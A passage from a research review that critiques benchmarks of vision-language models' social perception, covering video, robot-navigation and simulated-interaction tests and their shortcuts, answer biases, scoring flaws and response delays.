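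The benchmark has 2,023 questions about 94 clips from training videos for caregivers, in which actors play the people with dementia. GPT-4o answered every question under four conditions: no frames, a single frame, all the frames shuffled, and all the frames in order. It answered five times in each condition, with the options in a different order each time, and passed only if it was right every time. Each question's label depends on the least information GPT-4o needed to pass.

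Although 77.7 per cent of the questions were meant to require frames in the right order, only 34.8 per cent did, and GPT-4o could answer 49.8 per cent without any frames. One reason is that another model wrote the questions from text records of the clips. A question that seems to be about a sequence of events, such as what a caregiver should do after an outburst, may need only general knowledge about good care.

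Even 34.8 per cent may be too high, because five correct answers in a row is a strict requirement. Suppose GPT-4o has a 90 per cent chance of answering a question correctly whether or not the frames are in order, but can't answer it with fewer frames. It will pass each condition with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the probability that it passes with ordered frames and fails with shuffled ones is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.24. The test would therefore wrongly label about a quarter of such questions as needing the right order. For the same reason, GPT-4o could often answer more than 49.8 per cent of the questions blind.

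On average, 12 vision-language models were 17 points less accurate on questions that needed ordered frames. Part of this drop comes from how those questions were identified, since they are the ones GPT-4o had difficulty answering without ordered frames.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues use paired clips to prevent models from getting the answer from the question's wording. Thirty-eight of the training videos show an incident twice, once with a common but unhelpful response from the caregiver and once with the response that experts recommend. The researchers can use the same words for both clips when they ask whether the response was appropriate, so the text can't reveal the answer. A leading open model scored at chance on these judgments.

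They also tried to repair a model, Qwen3-VL-32B, by training it on each question twice, once with frames from the right clip and once with frames from an unrelated clip. For the unrelated clip, the correct answer was that there was not enough visual evidence. Their measure of how much the model depends on the video rose from −3.3 to +4.5 points. However, the unrelated clips always came from a different category of behaviour, so the model may have learned to detect that a question about getting dressed doesn't fit a scene in a hallway. That is useful, but it doesn't require the model to perceive what the two people are doing.

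People need no special training to notice when a video is blank or unrelated to a question. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five people answered questions about videos without knowing that some would be blank or unrelated. They chose "cannot determine" for every blank video and were right on 96 per cent of the unrelated ones. Offering models this option would make a blind test more informative, because a model that still names an intention without seeing the video is clearly guessing.

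### Closeness, setting and other visual cues

Even a model that relies entirely on the picture may use the wrong part of it. It could label a scene an interaction whenever two people stand close together, or a fight whenever it detects boxing gloves. However, people use such cues too. Two people who face each other at arm's length usually are interacting, and a viewer who ignored this would judge most scenes less accurately.

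A cue counts as a shortcut only if relying on it gives wrong answers when the cue doesn't match the interaction. The twelve layout numbers that Qin and Isik used to predict people's ratings are good evidence in ordinary clips, and so is head direction as a guide to gaze. But the layout numbers are misleading when two strangers are pressed face to face in a crowded lift, and head direction is misleading when someone glances sideways without turning. People can usually tell that the strangers aren't talking, because they don't rely on closeness alone. A benchmark has to include cases like these to test whether a model can do the same.

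Minimal pairs are the most direct way to control for such shortcuts. *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video* (Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert, 2026) uses a game engine to make four-second clips of two characters who start out facing each other. The street, the camera and the characters' positions don't reveal the answer. In one task, the model has to tell whether the characters are fighting or harmlessly dancing or standing around. In another, it has to say whether the left or the right character is attacking. The last task, on following, asks whether both characters are walking in the same direction or one is heading 30 degrees away from the other's course.

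The researchers made 40 clips for each answer and tested four models with four to eight billion parameters. Two of them, NVILA-8B-Video and VideoLLaMA3-7B, could reliably tell fighting from dancing. Gemma3-4B labelled too many harmless clips as violent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled too many fights as harmless. These last two might have done better on typical web videos by recognising the setting.

The models scored between 48.8 and 57.3 per cent on following, and with 80 clips, all of these scores are compatible with guessing. But this is weak evidence that they can't recognise following, because the prompt defines it oddly. It says that one character is following the other if both are "walking in the exact same direction", but a person can follow another from the side or cut a corner. Benschop and colleagues acknowledge that following is hard to see and that the question is also hard to understand.

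In the attack task, some errors that looked like failures of perception must have come from confusion over the words "left" and "right". Models made fewer mistakes on the same attack when the left character wore red, the right one wore blue and the prompt mentioned the colours. This fits the high scores in the test by Abtahi and Maksud, where the two men also wore red and blue.

These pairs rule out the setting and the starting distance as shortcuts, but fighting and dancing still involve very different movements, so a model could separate them by how fast the arms move. Two people carrying a box and two people fighting over it would make a closer pair, and a playful shove and an angry one would be closer still. Scoring by pair would also be stricter. A model that always answers "fighting" gets half of the clips right but never both clips in a pair. Benschop and colleagues therefore recommend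 also measuring consistency within pairs, although their own results are for single clips.

Concept Hacking (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking*) extends minimal pairs by targeting answers that models may have memorized. One item shows a bridge that appears to narrow in the distance, and the correct answer is that its width is constant. In the altered version, the bridge actually tapers, so the correct answer is reversed, while the question and everything else stay the same.

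Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested models on 45 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. In one pair, the ordinary picture shows a bridge that only appears to narrow with distance, and the altered one shows a bridge that really narrows. A model that has learned that bridges only appear to narrow gets the ordinary picture right but the altered one wrong. If a model instead takes pictures at face value, it gets the ordinary one wrong, and its correct answer on the altered one is right for the wrong reason. To get both right, a model has to tell the two bridges apart. The study found models with each of these flaws, though most scored above chance on both versions and below people. GPT-4o was among those that did well on the ordinary pictures and worse than chance on the altered ones.

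Li, Gao and colleagues report no simple link between a model's size and its performance on the altered pictures, so their results don't support their conclusion that larger models take more shortcuts instead of gaining understanding. The pairs cover nine basic abilities, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist, with only about five pairs for each. None of the pairs tests whether a model understands intentions, on which GPT-4o scored 85 per cent in the main benchmark and people scored 82.

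The method would suit social scenes well. Two boxers who embrace at the end of a match are still in a ring, wearing gloves and gripping each other, so a model that calls this a fight is probably relying on the setting. A clinch in the middle of a round, where a boxer holds on to the opponent to stop the punches, would test whether a model calls every such embrace friendly.

### Favourite answers

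A model may also tend to give the same answer regardless of what a clip shows. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this easy to detect. Its 20-second clips show two people chatting about questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. The model must identify whether the two already knew each other, as half of the 96 pairs did, or had just met. The right answer is a recorded fact, and the topic doesn't reveal it because every pair was playing the same game. Transcripts alone gave neither people nor models a reliable advantage.

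Between 25 and 35 people judged each clip in each format. The table compares single raters, their majority vote (the "crowd") and the best model. The last two columns show recall, which is the share of familiar pairs labelled "familiar" and the share of stranger pairs labelled "strangers".

| | Accuracy | Recall, familiar | Recall, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only: average person | 56.3 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
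| Sound only: crowd | 63.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Sound only: Gemini Pro | 66.7 | 39.6 | 93.8 |
| Video with sound: average person | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.2 |
| Video with sound: crowd | 71.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| Video with sound: Gemini Flash | 66.7 | 41.7 | 91.7 |

The accuracy of the best models is statistically indistinguishable from the crowd's, although 96 pairs are too few to rule out a difference of ten points. Recall for each type of pair shows a large difference that overall accuracy does not. With video, Gemini Flash recognised 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers but only 20 of the 48 familiar pairs. It answered "strangers" for 72 of the 96 clips, while the crowd's answers were nearly balanced. The audio model Voxtral had the opposite bias and labelled every pair familiar, which gave it an accuracy of 50 per cent.

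Two measures from signal detection theory separate this habit from the ability to tell the pairs apart. Let H be the share of familiar pairs labelled "familiar" and F the share of stranger pairs labelled "familiar". Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a preference for "strangers", and a negative c means a preference for "familiar".

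For Gemini Flash, the hit rate (H) is 20/48 and the false-alarm rate (F) is 4/48. With a small standard correction for extreme values, these become 0.418 and 0.092, and their z values are −0.21 and −1.33. This gives a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 0.77, compared with 1.16 and 0.06 for the crowd. So the model told the pairs apart about as well as the crowd but had a much stricter threshold for answering "familiar".

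Favouring the answer "strangers" lowers the strongest models' scores on a balanced test. Girard and colleagues recognise this in one place, but elsewhere they write that these models reach their accuracy through this preference. With the same d′ and no preference, Gemini Flash would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

On an unbalanced test, the same habit could raise the score a lot. If 80 per cent of the pairs were strangers and recall for each class stayed the same, the model would score 0.8 × 91.7 + 0.2 × 41.7 = 81.7 per cent and the crowd 73.6. The model would appear clearly better than people without having perceived anything more. If 80 per cent of the pairs were familiar, the model would score 51.7 per cent and the crowd 71.1. Balancing the test set removes this effect, and reporting recall for each class reveals the habit even when the set is unbalanced.

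Girard and colleagues point out that models differ in how strongly they prefer to expect strangers, and even in whether they do. Expecting strangers might be right if two people in a recording usually are strangers, but the models wouldn't differ this way if they had all learned that fact.

The models seem to have found useful information in the speakers' voices but little more in their faces and gestures. Adding video to the sound raised the crowd's accuracy by about eight points but left the best model's accuracy unchanged. Among models tested both with and without video, Gemini Flash improved by three points with video, Gemini Pro fell by nine and Meta's Muse Spark fell by three. The best scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because they come from the top performers among several models on a small set of clips.

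NEST tests whether models assume that people who are together must be reacting to each other. About a fifth of its clips contain no reaction. In one, a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere. When Huynh and colleagues asked whether someone had responded to an action, models without the video mostly answered no, and answered yes for only 15 to 27 per cent of the real reactions. With the video, they recognised 54 to 57 per cent of reactions between an adult and a child, but only 39 to 40 per cent of those between two adults or two children. The models may have relied partly on who was present rather than on what happened. They also missed many real reactions, which fits poorly with the idea that models read too much social meaning into scenes.

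### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One way to look for shortcuts is to ask a model what its answer is based on. In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) showed four models 30 images and asked what the people in them intended or felt, which visual cues suggested this and what might happen next. They scored the answers by hand against their own notes, giving a full point, half a point or nothing.

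| | Intention | Visual cues | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA (7 billion parameters) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

Models sometimes got the intention right while misreading the picture. GPT-4o mini mistook a purse for a camera but described the overall intention correctly. DeepSeek failed to recognise firefighters and police officers by their uniforms but correctly inferred what they were trying to do. Wen and colleagues ignored errors about objects when they marked the intentions, so such answers could still count as correct.

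These cases don't prove that the models used a shortcut. A person's posture may show what they intend whether they are holding a purse or a camera. A model's explanation may leave out cues that produced its answer, or mention cues that didn't affect it. A few striking examples from a set of 30 images that excluded ambiguous ones also can't show how common the problem is, especially in newer models.

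NEST shows a similar gap between answers and descriptions on a much larger scale. Asked to describe interactions in their own words, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned 22 per cent of the details in the annotators' descriptions and GPT-5 mini mentioned 44 per cent. According to Huynh and colleagues, the open models often gave generic descriptions such as "playing with toys" even of clips on which they had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. The description scores may be slightly too low, since the model that marked them missed some details that human judges accepted. Some of the gap also comes from how models word their descriptions, since a smaller Qwen model mentioned 12 percentage points more of the details after training on 485 clips from outside the benchmark. But in some cases, the multiple-choice options may have suggested the answer.

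One image in the study by Wen and colleagues shows a student who intends to cheat in an exam. All four models got it wrong, giving answers such as "focused" or "multitasking". Most of what is visible in an exam room, such as desks, paper and people bent over their work, suggests concentration whether or not anyone is cheating. A second photo in which the same student looks at their own paper would make this a minimal pair. A model that relied on the setting alone could answer "focused" for both photos and be right only about the second.

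## Tests of whether robots can read the people around them

In most video tests, the model watches people who can't see it and has no time limit, but a robot in a corridor is part of the scene. Its camera shows only what is visible from where it stands, and a correct answer is useless if it comes after someone has walked past. The robot also needs judgments that help it decide what to do next. *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to talk to a robot "but is currently waiting for their turn". "A man is standing near the robot" would be just as true, but the robot couldn't infer from it that it should finish with its current user first.

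The following tests use recordings made by robots or in front of them. A wrong answer has no consequences, unlike in tests where the model acts.

### Moving through a crowd

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes people's answers to 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 scenes from a university campus, where a human operator steered a robot through crowds. Each scene lasts 2.5 seconds and contains almost seven people on average. The models receive ten frames from the robot's camera, each with an overhead map of the scene. Numbered circles mark the people in both views.

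Some questions are about space, such as whether Person 2 is ahead of the robot or to its left. Others are about movement, such as whether Person 2 ends up closer. The social questions are about whether the robot and the person affect each other's movements, and whether each is avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering the other.

At least five people answered each question, and they often disagreed. The researchers therefore score an answer by its probability of agreement, which is the share of people who gave the same answer. Suppose three of five people say that the robot is "not considering" Person 3, one says "avoiding" and one says "yielding to". A model that answers "not considering" scores 3/5 = 0.6, one that answers "avoiding" scores 0.2, and one that answers "following" scores 0. No answer to this question can score more than 0.6. (A second version of the score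 divides by this maximum, so the three answers would get 1, 0.33 and 0.)

The table shows the average probability of agreement.

| | Space | Movement | Social | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Simple rules | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Average person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
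| Gemini 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The best vision-language model, o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than the average person did, but less often than a short list of rules did. The rules use each person's estimated coordinates. They draw one line from the robot to its goal and another along the person's path. If the lines cross, the rules count the person as affecting the robot and the robot as avoiding the person. They then give the same answer for how the person is responding to the robot.

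These rules don't represent what anyone wants or has noticed. They also rely on estimated coordinates, and the tracking software that produces them was off by 0.67 metres on average in a check on other recordings.

### Why the rules did better

*STARS* (Tsoi, Munje and colleagues, 2026) used part of the same benchmark to examine what each pedestrian was doing about the robot. The right answer is usually "not considering", because most people in a crowd have nothing to do with the robot. Random guesses weighted by the frequency of each answer had a 0.54 probability of agreement, compared with 0.49 for Gemini. One stripped-down model reached 0.62 without correctly identifying anyone as avoiding or following the robot, so it must have answered "not considering" nearly every time.

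The results from Munje and colleagues show a similar pattern for the question of what the robot is doing about each person.

| Model | "Not considering" as share of answers | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 84% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 52% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 12% | 0.25 |

Models that gave this answer more often scored higher. A model that perceives the scene well would also give it often, so the pattern doesn't prove that o4-mini was guessing. But a high score on this question is weak evidence of perception.

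The models also had trouble with basic perception. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 people's most common answers to the questions about space and movement, its average score on the social questions rose from 0.64 to 0.70, about the same as the rules' score. Part of this gain is trivial because one supplied answer was whether the person was in the robot's way, which almost answers the question of whether the person affected the robot. The researchers checked for this and found smaller gains, but still on every social question.

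So both explanations are partly right. The task needs little social understanding, and the models often fail at the spatial perception it does need. Even a model with perfect social understanding could beat the rules by only 0.05 on the social questions. The rules score 0.71, and the highest possible score, which comes from always giving the most common human answer, is 0.76.

Scenes where the rules fail would be more informative. For example, if someone stops in the robot's path and waves it past, the lines cross and the rules give the answer "avoiding", even though the person is yielding.

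Another remedy is to score each answer category separately, as Tsoi and colleagues do. They average the F1 scores for "avoid", "follow" and "not consider", so a model that always answers "not consider" gets only about 0.29. Their own small network, which receives people's positions and movements but no images, scored 0.50. Its F1 was 0.41 for "follow" (Gemini scored zero) but only 0.24 for "avoid" (Gemini scored 0.22). Unlike Gemini, the network had the advantage of training on answers from this benchmark.

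Munje and colleagues also tested whether better scene understanding would help a robot choose where to go. Models picked the robot's next position from points marked on the image, and the right answer was where the human operator had steered it. o4-mini chose correctly 36 per cent of the time with no further information, 39 per cent when given its own answers about the scene, and 46 per cent when given people's answers. Random answers lowered its accuracy to 31 per cent. The supplied answers included what the robot should do about each person, such as avoid or follow them, so the improvement may come as much from advice about the next move as from a better understanding of the scene.

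### When the answer comes too late

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIBench*, measured how long models take to answer as well as how often they are right. Their 1,000 questions cover five areas, with 200 questions each:

- gestures, posture and gaze, including whether a signal is meant for the robot or for someone beside it
- spoken instructions that are ambiguous or contain a mistake
- where people, objects and the robot are in relation to each other
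- which of several paths through a crowd is most considerate
- recognising the same person in another picture

The table leaves out the last area because some models refused to identify people or couldn't process several images.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 50 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 2.7 |
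| InternVL2.5-8B | 31 | 1.4 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 30 | 0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 12 | 0.65 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 10 | 0.51 |

Shi and colleagues set the limit for natural interaction at 0.7 seconds. Only the two smallest models met it, and both scored well below the roughly 22 per cent expected from guessing.

A benchmark could include delay in its score by counting only answers that arrive in time. Going by these average delays, Gemini 1.5 Pro would rank first under a three-second limit, and o3 would score close to zero. The right limit depends on the task. The 0.7-second figure comes from research on conversation, where people notice a longer pause before a reply. A robot deciding whom to greet next may have several seconds, while one about to bump into someone may have less than 0.7.

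The average accuracy also doesn't show how widely chance levels differ between areas. Random guessing would score 43 per cent on relations between people, objects and the robot, where no model scored above 42 per cent. It would score only 1 per cent on gestures, posture and gaze, so o3's 48 per cent there is far above chance. People scored at least 90 per cent in every area, but only one expert answered the questions in each, and could learn from one question to the next.

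All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the delays of those that run on company servers depend on the internet connection. The exact times will have changed, but more recent measurements show that delay is still a problem.

### Who is about to reach for the tray?

For *HUI360*, Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues (2026) recorded people around a robot with a 360-degree camera over three months. The robot carries a tray, and some passers-by take something from it or put something on it. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (September 2026), Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi used 100 clips from these recordings to test whether people and models could predict who would use the tray. Twenty-five clips end about a second before the person uses it. The other 75 show people who never used it, and end about a second before the person appears largest on camera.

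The researchers compared three types of input. Some judges received only body pose, which is the positions of the person's joints over time. Others received video with the person's location marked. The researchers also tested vision-language models on a single cropped image of the person, either alone or with the video.

The three pose networks are small and were trained on other clips from the same robot. The vision-language models had no such training. The table shows results for humans and a selection of the models.

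| | Input | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 87 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| People | Body pose | 79 | 0.57 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Cropped image | 79 | 0.57 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Video and cropped image | 68 | 0.53 | 6.5 |
| ST-GCN (pose network) | Body pose | 63 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Video | 54 | 0.48 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Video | 60 | 0.47 | 6.2 |
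| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Video | 53 | 0.43 | 6.1 |
| LSTM (pose network) | Body pose | 71 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Always "yes" | – | 25 | 0.40 | – |
| Always "no" | – | 75 | 0 | – |

The last two rows follow from the 25 to 75 split and show how misleading accuracy alone would be here. Several F1 scores are barely higher than a robot would get by always expecting someone to use its tray.

The best pose network, ST-GCN, had a higher F1 score than ten of the twelve runs in which a vision-language model received video. The video also shows the body, so ST-GCN's advantage was most likely its training, which let it learn how people move just before they reach for this tray. The vision-language models' explanations often mainly cited whether the person was approaching. This is a poor predictor here, because many people who never used the tray were also approaching when the clip ended.

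ST-GCN was still not very good, finding 18 of the 25 people who used the tray but raising 30 false alarms. Qwen3.5-35B, given one cropped image, found 14 and raised 10 false alarms. With so few positive clips, the difference between their F1 scores could easily be due to chance. But the result shows that a large model can match or beat a pose network when given one clear image, and that Qwen's low score on video isn't due to a general inability to judge people.

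Unlike most of the questions about crowds, this task requires more than simple geometry. People's F1 score was 0.20 higher with video than with pose alone, so the video must contain useful cues that joint positions don't capture, such as gaze and whether someone's hands are full. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues propose comparing the vision-language models with smaller video models trained on the same recordings, which would help show how much of the pose networks' success is due to training.

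The pose networks have a much clearer advantage in speed. ST-GCN takes five milliseconds, not counting the time needed to extract the joints, which the researchers assume is possible in real time. Every vision-language model took at least 2.5 seconds in the main test, so its answer would have arrived after the person had touched the tray. Turning off Qwen3.5-35B's step-by-step reasoning cut its time on video from 6.2 to 1.4 seconds and lowered its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.42. That is a modest loss, but the answer would still be slightly late. (People's times presumably include watching the clip and choosing an answer, so they don't show how fast someone would react in person.)

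### A new robot in a new place

A simple cue can predict contact well if the clips are cut in a way that favours it. In *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the recordings from the tray robot and tested them on recordings from two mobile rubbish bins in New York squares. No trained model ranked people better than a rule that ordered them by how large they appeared in the last frame. The rule's average precision was 0.18, compared with 0.17 for the best trained model and 0.03 for guessing. Networks given only pose scored about 0.05.

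Yang and colleagues explain that a person's apparent size helps predict who will touch the robot partly because of how the clips are cut. Anyone about to touch a robot has to be close to it, while a passer-by may look small even at the closest point. In everyday use, a robot can't wait to find out when each person will be closest. It would have to compare a passer-by who is near now with someone who is still far away but will soon reach for the tray, so size would be less helpful.

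When the researchers swapped the training and test robots, pose became much more useful. The best model combined pose, head direction, and the person's size and position, and scored 0.53, compared with 0.34 for size alone. A cue that works for one robot may therefore fail for another. Whether someone faced the robot, which also helped predict people's ratings of short films, was a useful cue at both sites. An upward or downward head tilt had the opposite meaning at the second site, perhaps because the cameras were at different heights.

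A robot also needs a threshold score above which it prepares for contact. With thresholds chosen on the first robot's recordings, the neural networks that used size and position detected at most 17 per cent of the people who touched the second robot. Their scores were generally lower in the new setting, so hardly anyone passed the threshold. The networks could still rank people better than chance, so a benchmark that measures only ranking would not reveal this failure.

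### Recognising a robot's social mistakes

A robot that talks with people also has to notice when it has interrupted someone or misunderstood what they want. For *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 403 videos, totaling more than 3,500 minutes, of people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot that can turn its head and body but has no arms. In some conversations Jibo coached people on their wellbeing, and in others it exchanged personal stories with them.

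Three trained annotators marked where the robot made a social error or showed social competence, and noted why. For each error, they also noted what the robot should have done instead. If a person says "I'll be right back" and the robot keeps talking, for example, the error is a failure to understand the person's intention.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of models and inputs on eight tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of them, with the best model for each.

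| Task | People | Best model | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, competence or neither | 57 | 32 | 33 |
| Error or no error | 77 | 55 | 50 |
| What happened before | 77 | 66 | 20 |
| What happened next | 87 | 69 | 20 |
| Why it was an error | 63 | 55 | 20 |
| What the robot should have done | 54 | 48 | 20 |

Models were much better at explaining an error than at noticing one. The prompts for the last two tasks already state that the robot made an error, which a robot in a real conversation would have to detect by itself. The wrong options also come from other clips, which allows the same shortcut as the repaired Social-IQ questions.

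The low human score on the first task suggests that its labels are partly a matter of opinion. A passage is labeled "neither" if no annotator marked it, but an ordinary polite reply could reasonably count as competence.

SHREC also tests vision less than its videos might suggest. On all eight tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy with images was within three percentage points of its accuracy with the transcript alone. Most of the annotations are based on what was said, and the image-based models received only 15 frames per passage. The released recordings have one frame per second, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge can hide short pauses and shifts of gaze. A reply often seems rude or badly timed because of these cues.

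*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, October 2026) reports preliminary results for Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model specialised for robots. Using only transcripts, the model correctly classified 29.6 per cent of the passages as error, competence or neither, compared with a published score of 26 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Both scores are below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini scored 38.2 per cent on identifying which social skill was involved, such as recognising emotion or taking turns, while GPT-4o mini scored 41 per cent. Adding one still image raised Gemini's score on classifying passages to 31.1 per cent but lowered its score on identifying skills to 34.2 per cent.

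Weiner and Korpan used only one of SHREC's three sets of conversations for these scores. They also couldn't compare the model with the general-purpose Gemini models from the original study, because Google no longer offers them. The differences may therefore come from the model family rather than the model's specialisation for robots.

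## Whether seeing an interaction leads to good cooperation

Much of the interest in social perception rests on the assumption that machines will cooperate better with people if they understand what people are doing. Suppose Anna is struggling with one end of a box while a robot stands nearby. To help, the robot has to notice the strain in her arms and recognize that she needs help and isn't just pausing to rest. It then has to choose a suitable action, such as taking the other end, and do it without dropping the box. The outcome also depends on how Anna reacts, since she may let go in surprise if she doesn't see the robot coming.

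Most social perception benchmarks test only noticing and interpreting, and doing both well doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a robot succeeds at each of the five steps 80 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all five in 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of attempts. Perfect noticing and interpreting would raise this only to 0.8³, or 51 per cent. A good outcome is also weak evidence of good perception, because a robot can succeed with very little perception, for example by asking Anna whether she wants help.

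Six studies from 2026 measure several of these steps, though none of them with a human partner.

### Selling clothes to simulated customers

*From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALIVE-World, a simulated world where a vision-language model controls a character that can walk, look at people, gesture and speak. In one scenario, it plays a shop assistant who serves up to three customers. In the other, it joins a group discussion and tries to get three other characters to agree on its proposal. Other vision-language models play the other characters. Each character keeps scores for how much it likes the others and how interested it is in a product or proposal, and updates them as the scene unfolds.

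Before each action, the tested model describes the scene and infers what the other characters feel and want. The researchers compare these outputs with the simulator's records to score perception and understanding. Influence is the average of the other characters' liking and interest over time. The outcome is the share of customers who buy something or, in the discussion, how much of the model's proposal is kept.

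The table shows the shopping results for six of the 12 models. The columns for perception and understanding each average two scores.

| | Perception (%) | Understanding (%) | Liking (0–10) | Interest in products | Customers who bought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.5 | 72.3 | 7.85 | 12.77 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.1 | 63.3 | 7.33 | 10.49 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 58.6 | 8.09 | 14.46 | 62.5 |
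| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 72.8 | 68.9 | 6.35 | 7.40 | 21.9 |
| o3 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 7.73 | 17.73 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 65.1 | 54.3 | 6.07 | 8.03 | 15.6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that strong perception does not guarantee success. Their main example, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, is a poor one because its average perception score ranks eleventh of the 12 models. Gemini 3 Pro is a better example because it had the highest scores for perception and understanding but came only sixth in sales. o3 came ninth in perception and tied for second in sales.

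Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between perception and success is 0.26 in the shop and 0.15 in the discussion. The rank correlation between understanding and sales is −0.12. But with only 12 models, the true correlation between perception and sales could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so perception may matter a good deal. The sales figures are also noisy. Almost all of them correspond to whole numbers out of 32, which would mean 14 sales for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

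The perception score has two problems. In the shop, half of it comes from identifying where people are, but the model is also told separately roughly where nearby people are, so it may not need the picture for this. Each model's behavior also changes the situations it is tested on, because customers behave differently around a pushy assistant than around a quiet one.

Some individual failures show more clearly what goes wrong between perceiving an interaction and cooperating well. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct correctly inferred that a customer was sad and wanted practical clothes, but then made an unsuitable recommendation that frustrated the customer. In scenes with three customers, an agent might wait outside a fitting room while one of them changed and the others walked out. The agent could have avoided this by dividing its attention, without reading any subtle cues.

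Influence had a rank correlation with sales of 0.91 for liking and 0.96 for interest. Correlations this high are almost inevitable, because the customers' decisions depend on the same internal scores.

Success in these scenarios is also different from cooperation. In the discussion, GPT-5 was the least liked of the 12 models but had the second-best outcome. An assistant that persuades an impulsive customer to buy three jackets scores well even if the customer needed none of them.

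### Failing to see or failing to use what is seen

A model that overlooks someone's distress may have missed the expression on their face, or recognised it but not acted on it. In *Can Agents Read the Room?*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures with AgentViSS, a set of 240 scenes based on the sitcom *Friends*. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture show that he isn't, and a good reply from Monica takes this into account.

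Models play the characters for up to 15 turns, with a picture of the group and a portrait of each character. In some runs, the model sees these pictures when it decides what to say. In others, it first describes the visible expressions and postures, then decides what to say using the description instead of the pictures. A model that can't recognise an expression will describe it wrongly, so the description shouldn't help much. If the description is accurate and the model behaves better with it, the model could see the cue but wasn't making full use of it when it had the pictures.

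Each character has four tasks. This table shows the average scores of the seven models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | With descriptions | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Speak in the assigned style, such as hiding information | 93.93 | 94.01 |
| Handle conflict in the assigned way, such as avoiding it | 95.14 | 94.40 |
| Adapt to what others say and show | 49.60 | 31.21 |
| Reach a particular social outcome | 75.16 | 73.60 |

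Only the adaptation scores changed much. People then rated the descriptions by four of the models on a scale from 1 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions averaged 2.94, and its adaptation score rose from 34.10 with pictures to 71.75 with descriptions. Qwen3.5-9B's descriptions averaged 2.09, and its score rose by only about six points. Wan and colleagues conclude that the stronger model can see the cues but often fails to use them, while smaller models may have both problems. Models still adapted better with pictures than with no visual information.

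Part of the gain may come from the scoring. To get full marks for adapting, a character has to notice a cue, "provide an explicit analysis of that perception" and change its behaviour. The judges also read the character's private thoughts. A model that has just received a written list of expressions is more likely to mention them there, while one that responds kindly to Chandler's expression without analysing it may lose marks. The system prompt for the runs with descriptions also includes an instruction to infer the others' states from what the model has read, which the prompt for the runs with pictures lacks.

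The small change in outcomes fits this explanation, since better adaptation should help characters get what they want. But only 85 of the 585 outcomes clearly depended on visible cues. Models averaged 56.53 on these and 77.42 on the rest, and they scored lower on the visual outcomes in both kinds of run. Judging only what the characters say and do, and not their private thoughts, would show more clearly how much the descriptions improve behaviour.

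### Sending signals that nobody follows

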